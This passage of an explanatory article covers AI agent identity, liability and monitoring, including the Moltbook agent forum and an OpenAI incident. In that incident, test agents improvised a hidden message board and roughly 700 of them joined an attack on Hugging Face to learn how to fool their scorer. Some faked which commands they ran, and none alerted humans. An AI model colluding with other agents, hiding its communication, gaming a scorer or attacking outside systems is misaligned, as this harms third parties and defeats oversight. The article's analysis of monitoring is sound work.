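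The method works because the issuer's secret exponent undoes the cubing. Signing the disguised number gives 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2, which the browser can divide out.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the shop has seen 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together, because the 7 could have hidden a different token. For example, a token number of 2 disguised with 26 also gives 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add a step that stops people from inventing valid pairs.

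Tokens can also enforce a limit. If the issuer gives each person five a day and the shop accepts each token only once, nobody can use them to open more than five accounts a day there. The shop knows the limit holds without knowing how many tokens each person has used. Cloudflare is working on MOLE, a protocol for limiting how often visitors make requests without giving each visitor an identifier.

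The drawback is that if an agent uses a token to place a fraudulent order, even the shop and the issuer together can't use the token to find the buyer. The token also doesn't prove that a person is watching the agent, since Sarah may have gone to bed or sold her tokens to someone else. The shop might still recognise her from her IP address or delivery address, even though the token doesn't identify her.

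Anonymous tokens therefore suit reading, searching, voting and opening free accounts, where a site mostly needs to prevent one visitor from acting as thousands. For a refund or a bank transfer, a person must be able to answer for the action later, so an identifier that differs from site to site, with the person's name held elsewhere, seems a better fit. The danger is that sites will ask for more identification than they need. For example, a shop that can require a unique identifier at checkout may find it convenient to require one from people who are only browsing.

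### Who has to answer for a mistake?

Companies usually make the customer responsible for an agent's actions, as JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's terms do. Bank of America also told customers never to share their login with an agent and said they are responsible for what follows if they do, according to Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*.

In the SEON poll of American adults, however, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud. A customer who expects that company to pay may be surprised to learn that her bank's terms put the loss on her.

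Walmart announced in October that each agent would get its own profile within the customer's account, with either approval for every purchase or a spending limit such as $50 or $100. Like delegated access to a bank account, this would provide better evidence by separating the agent's purchases from the customer's and showing whether the agent had stayed within its limit. It wouldn't determine who pays for a purchase the customer didn't want.

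The law offers some help, though much of it is older than AI agents. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, says that Americans' protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. The large body of law on acting for someone else was written for human representatives, such as estate agents. A court could apply it to Sarah's assistant, but would first need evidence of what she had authorised.

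### What the law requires agents to disclose

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known duty to disclose that a system is AI. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt.

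If Sarah's agent phones a hotel, the receptionist who answers should learn that the caller is an AI system. But if the agent books the same room through the hotel's website, only software receives the request, and Article 50(1) doesn't require the agent to disclose that it is AI. It is less clear whether the duty applies when the agent fills in a contact form that an employee reads the next morning. Even where the duty applies, disclosing that the caller is AI satisfies it. The receptionist needn't learn which agent is calling, who operates it or whom it acts for.

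In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity more directly, but its guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and received about 650 responses, most of which favoured adapting existing standards over creating new ones. In August it warned that people were sharing too many of their credentials with agents. Biometric Update reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, including ways to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish that somebody has delegated authority to them.

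Neither Article 50(1) nor NIST's work requires an agent to identify itself to another machine, but a bank or shop can still require this in its terms and conditions. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has set up a group to work on rules for agents' identity and authority, and scheduled the group's first in-person meeting for 30 November.

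## Do separate channels make agents easier or harder to monitor?

Moving agents' traffic into a separate channel puts it in one place, but this helps people oversee the agents only if four conditions hold. Something has to record the traffic. Someone needs access to the record in a form they can understand. They have to look at it in time to intervene. And they, or someone they can reach, have to be able to stop the agents.

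Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A shop may keep perfect logs of its agent channel but not read them until a customer complains. A visitor to a public forum may spot a scam within a minute but have no power over the agents running it. Two events in 2026 tested these conditions on channels where only agents wrote. Anyone could watch one of the channels, and the other was inside a company that hadn't meant to create it.

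### Moltbook, a forum anyone could watch

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, opened it in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, while people may only read. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) quotes the site's invitation, "Humans welcome to observe."

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) describes how an agent joins the site. The user tells the agent to read a file of instructions, and the agent registers through an API and receives an access key and a link. The user can follow the link to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Before a post appears, the site may set a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for software and hard for people. Passing it shows that software took part but doesn't show whether the software decided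 what to say.

Most Moltbook users never claim their agent's account. On 1 October the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified link to a person. The totals are also doubtful. When Moltbook claimed 1.5 million members, one researcher's analysis suggested that the activity of about 500,000 of them came from a single address, according to Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*.

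Researchers quickly began studying the agents' posts. *Agents in the Wild* covers nine days in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Safety-related themes appeared in 28.7% of the content. Of the attacks the study identified, 31.9% used social engineering (talking the target into something harmful) and only 3.7% used prompt injection. A filter that caught every prompt injection but nothing else would have missed more than nine in ten of these attacks. Hostile posts received six times as much engagement as ordinary ones.

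*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik that found 18.4% of posts contained language encouraging others to act. That figure is hard to interpret because such language includes both harmless advice, such as restarting a server, and dangerous advice, such as handing over a password.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the largest sample, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. Unlike on human forums, votes did not keep pace with the size of a discussion. Monitors could use patterns like these as a baseline for normal behaviour.

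MoltBook limited how fast outsiders could read its posts. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) set out to collect 10,000 posts but obtained only 3,050 because of limits on the site's API and other access restrictions.

### Were the agents writing for themselves?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded religions or declared hostility toward humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, but Li (2026) concluded in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people had driven the overwhelming majority of the viral stories.

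Li used the timing of posts to look for signs that a person was prompting an agent. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps stepping in should post less regularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes give about 0.02, while gaps of 2, 5, 200 and 33 minutes give about 1.4, a value that suggests someone was prompting the agent by hand. Li applied the method to 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments.

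The timing of an agent's activity can reveal when a person stepped in, but not what the agent had been told beforehand. Exame points out that an agent may return every half hour without a command while its operator still chooses its goals and topics. A perfectly regular agent could be preaching a religion because its owner set it up to do so as a joke, while irregular activity could result from an owner switching off their laptop at night.

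This makes a public forum harder to use as an early warning. Observers who took the hostile posts at face value would have raised the alarm over people's jokes, but learning to dismiss such posts could lead them to dismiss a real one.

### The exposed database, and what became of the site

On 31 January, within days of Moltbook's launch, researchers disclosed that the site had left its database open. *A Social Media Network Exclusively for AI Agents* (LampLighter, 2026) reproduces a summary reporting that 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the tokens agents use to access the site were exposed. Anyone who took a token could have posted as that agent, so even a complete record of the posts couldn't prove who wrote them. The security firm Wiz, which examined the database, also found private messages between agents, which were not part of what people had been invited to observe.

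Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the site grew quieter and more technical. Exame collected 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments and compared the viral phase with June to September. References to Crustafarianism, the agents' lobster-themed religion, fell from 16.7% of sampled posts to 0.7%. Posts about security and permissions doubled to 13.8%. The ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of the later posts, up from 6% in the viral phase, so anyone monitoring the site in those later months mostly saw posts from a handful of agents.

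Moltbook gave researchers a large record of agents talking to each other, mostly in language people could read, and a serious security flaw was discovered quickly. But it was much less useful for supervising any particular agent. Readers couldn't see the instructions behind a post or what an agent did on its user's computer after reading one. They also had no way to stop an agent. Moltbook could close an account, but the agent would keep running wherever its operator had put it. For more than 90% of accounts, the site had no verified link to a person it could contact.

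### The message board inside OpenAI

In the second case, by contrast, the company that could stop the agents also owned the system where they were talking. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI says its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

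The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The board was inside a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. OpenAI staff with access to the store could have read the messages, but Hugging Face and the public could not. Most of the messages were in clipped English. The first was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. A person can tell that this is a request for help, but would need to know the task to understand "no consumer", which meant that nothing in the target program used the output of the faulty code. The agents also shared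 at least 5,855 files, mostly compressed, of which the investigators decoded 4,489.

Staff had already seen an earlier board that the agents used. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and disallowed internet access | Agents went on using the board |
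| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | The store had failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI replaced the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |
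| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and disabled 311 repositories used for messages |

Agents used boards of this kind, with interruptions, for 69 days, from the first known post on 12 May to the shutdown on 20 July. The decision on 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, is the most revealing. An alert had led responders to the readable messages in time, and they could have recommended stopping the test, but they didn't recognise how serious the situation was. OpenAI adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication.

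Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts by agents to warn a human. They found none, though in three to six cases an agent briefly considered it.

### What the record was good for afterwards

The record was excellent evidence. Wijk and colleagues worked from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They could tell when agents joined, which ones handed out assignments and why agents took part in the attack. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained.

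The record had gaps because some agents communicated elsewhere and many transcripts lacked short stretches of activity. In about 7% of transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, though the investigators found only small, obvious tests of this trick. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI told them that replacing the store had erased the earlier board's messages, although OpenAI's own report says it preserved the old store's storage.

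Access mattered as much as the quality of the record. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Those covered only around 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators didn't receive the nearly complete set until their third visit. An outside investigator who had stopped after the first visit would have missed most of what happened and couldn't have known how much was missing.

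### How long would it take to read?

Volume is an obvious but weak excuse for not reading agents' messages. The example messages that Wijk and colleagues reproduce are often about 30 words long, counting each abbreviation as a word. At 200 words a minute, a person could read a message of that length in about nine seconds, and 70,000 of them in about 175 hours, or a little over four working weeks.

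The messages arrived over about 121 hours, so two people reading at all times could have kept up on average, though not at the busiest hours. They also wouldn't have needed to read every message to notice the cheating. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 10 July, the day before the breach of Hugging Face, more than half of the messages concerned ways to trick the scorer. If someone had picked ten messages at random that day, the chance that none was about cheating would have been less than one in a thousand.

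The messages are harder to understand than to read, since many make little sense without the agent's transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Reading a transcript of 3 million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, would take about 188 hours, longer than reading the whole board. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person about 120 years of full-time work. People could have noticed the problem by sampling the board, but they would have needed software to investigate it.

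### Can AI monitors do the reading?

Experiments from 2025 suggest that AI models are better at recognising types of failure than at finding where a failure began. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had experts label transcripts of agents working together for 14 types of failure, such as ignoring another agent's input. OpenAI's o1 model, given a few examples, agreed with the experts on 94% of the labels. This figure overstates the agreement, because most failures are absent from most transcripts, so a model that always answered "no" would often be right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 between the model and the experts, compared with 0.88 among the experts themselves.

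Zhang, Yin and colleagues set a harder task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The models were told that each task had failed, information a real monitor usually lacks.

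Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither involved agents working together against their operator's wishes. Wijk and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to investigate agents that had done so. It could search material no human team could have covered, but it was unreliable. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the faked commands, and a later search for tampering found at least 96. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

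OpenAI is more optimistic. It says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, a separate system that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it examined. These claims are plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested its tools on an incident it already understood, and it doesn't say how often they raise false alarms.

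False alarms matter more under OpenAI's new rule, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Suppose a test launches 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 20 false alerts and could spend ten hours clearing them. That seems acceptable for a dangerous test, but ten times as many false alerts would make people eager to dismiss them. The rule still addresses what went wrong in June, because staff are now expected to stop when they are unsure whether an alert is real.

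### A company that routes its agents through a gateway

Many companies have agents that call other agents. A company can send these calls through a gateway, a server that checks and records each request before passing it on. If an agent misbehaves, staff can cut off its access there without shutting down the others.

A gateway's log can be hard to follow when hundreds of tasks run at once. A trace identifier solves this by giving every request in a task the same number. The gateway creates this number when the task begins, and each agent's software copies it into any request the agent makes. Each request also gets its own step number and the number of the step that caused it. The W3C's Trace Context standard defines a common format, with 32 characters for the task number and 16 for the step number.

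Suppose a customer returns a pair of $80 shoes. With short step numbers for readability, the shop's log for that trace might look like this:

| Step | Caused by | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Customer's agent | Returns agent | Return order 4417 |
| 2 | 1 | Returns agent | Orders agent | Check the price and delivery date |
| 3 | 1 | Returns agent | Refunds agent | Refund $80 |
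| 4 | 3 | Refunds agent | Payment system | Pay $800 to the customer's card |
| 5 | 1 | Returns agent | Courier's agent | Collect the parcel on Tuesday |

The refund went wrong between steps 3 and 4, so the refunds agent made the mistake. Without the trace, someone would have to match the entries by time and order number. An automatic check could also compare the two amounts and hold the payment, which is a much better safeguard than a log someone reads on Friday.

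The trace becomes much less useful at step 5, where the request leaves the company. The shop's gateway records what its agent asked for and what the courier's agent replied. If the courier's agent passes the job to a subcontractor and the parcel disappears, the shop can't see that exchange. The courier may keep the shop's identifier, which would make the two companies' logs easier to match later, or replace it with its own. Either way, the shop has to ask for the courier's records. The identifier alone isn't proof of anything, because any sender can copy or invent one.

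When agents cross between companies, different companies may meet the four conditions at different times. In the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could end the tests, and it learned of the connection a week later.

A gateway can also monitor only the traffic that passes through it, and may not identify that traffic's purpose. OpenAI's package store was a kind of gateway, an internal service where agents were meant to get software instead of contacting outside sites directly, but the agents used it to leave messages for each other. Before July, many agents shared the same login for the store, so staff couldn't tell from the login alone which agent had left a message. Separate credentials and trace identifiers would have made that easier to establish, but someone would still have had to ask why agents were writing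 to a service meant for downloads.

### What each kind of separation changes

A separate channel for agents mostly makes monitoring easier when the service controls it, because the service gets a separate log of agents' requests and a way to suspend agents. The service can still monitor its ordinary website, but staff may stop doing so if they believe all the agents are using the separate channel. Recording requests and suspending agents are the easy parts. How well monitoring works also depends on how many agents use the channel and whether a person, or an automatic check that can hold a payment, reviews requests before harm is done.

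An agent-only channel usually makes monitoring harder because it removes people from the conversation. An employee who received a message asking her to help break into another company might well have told somebody. Of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board, about 700 joined in. But such a channel can provide a full record of how agents influence each other, which would be hard to reconstruct from thousands of private exchanges. This helps only if the operator keeps the messages in a form that people or tested tools can read.

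Making the channel public doesn't solve the problem, since almost none of Moltbook's many readers could stop an agent. A company that keeps the channel internal has the record and can stop the agents, but OpenAI was in that position in June and let the test continue. The better arrangement is probably an internal channel with automatic alerts, a rule to pause the agents when staff can't explain an alert, and outside investigators who can obtain the whole record.

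Monitoring would also have to cover channels that nobody planned. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this training led some of them to improvise channels when the tool was switched off. The incident shows that an operator can't find all of its agents' conversations by watching only the channels it built for them. Because the agents had no approved channel at the time, it doesn't show whether they would have stayed on one.
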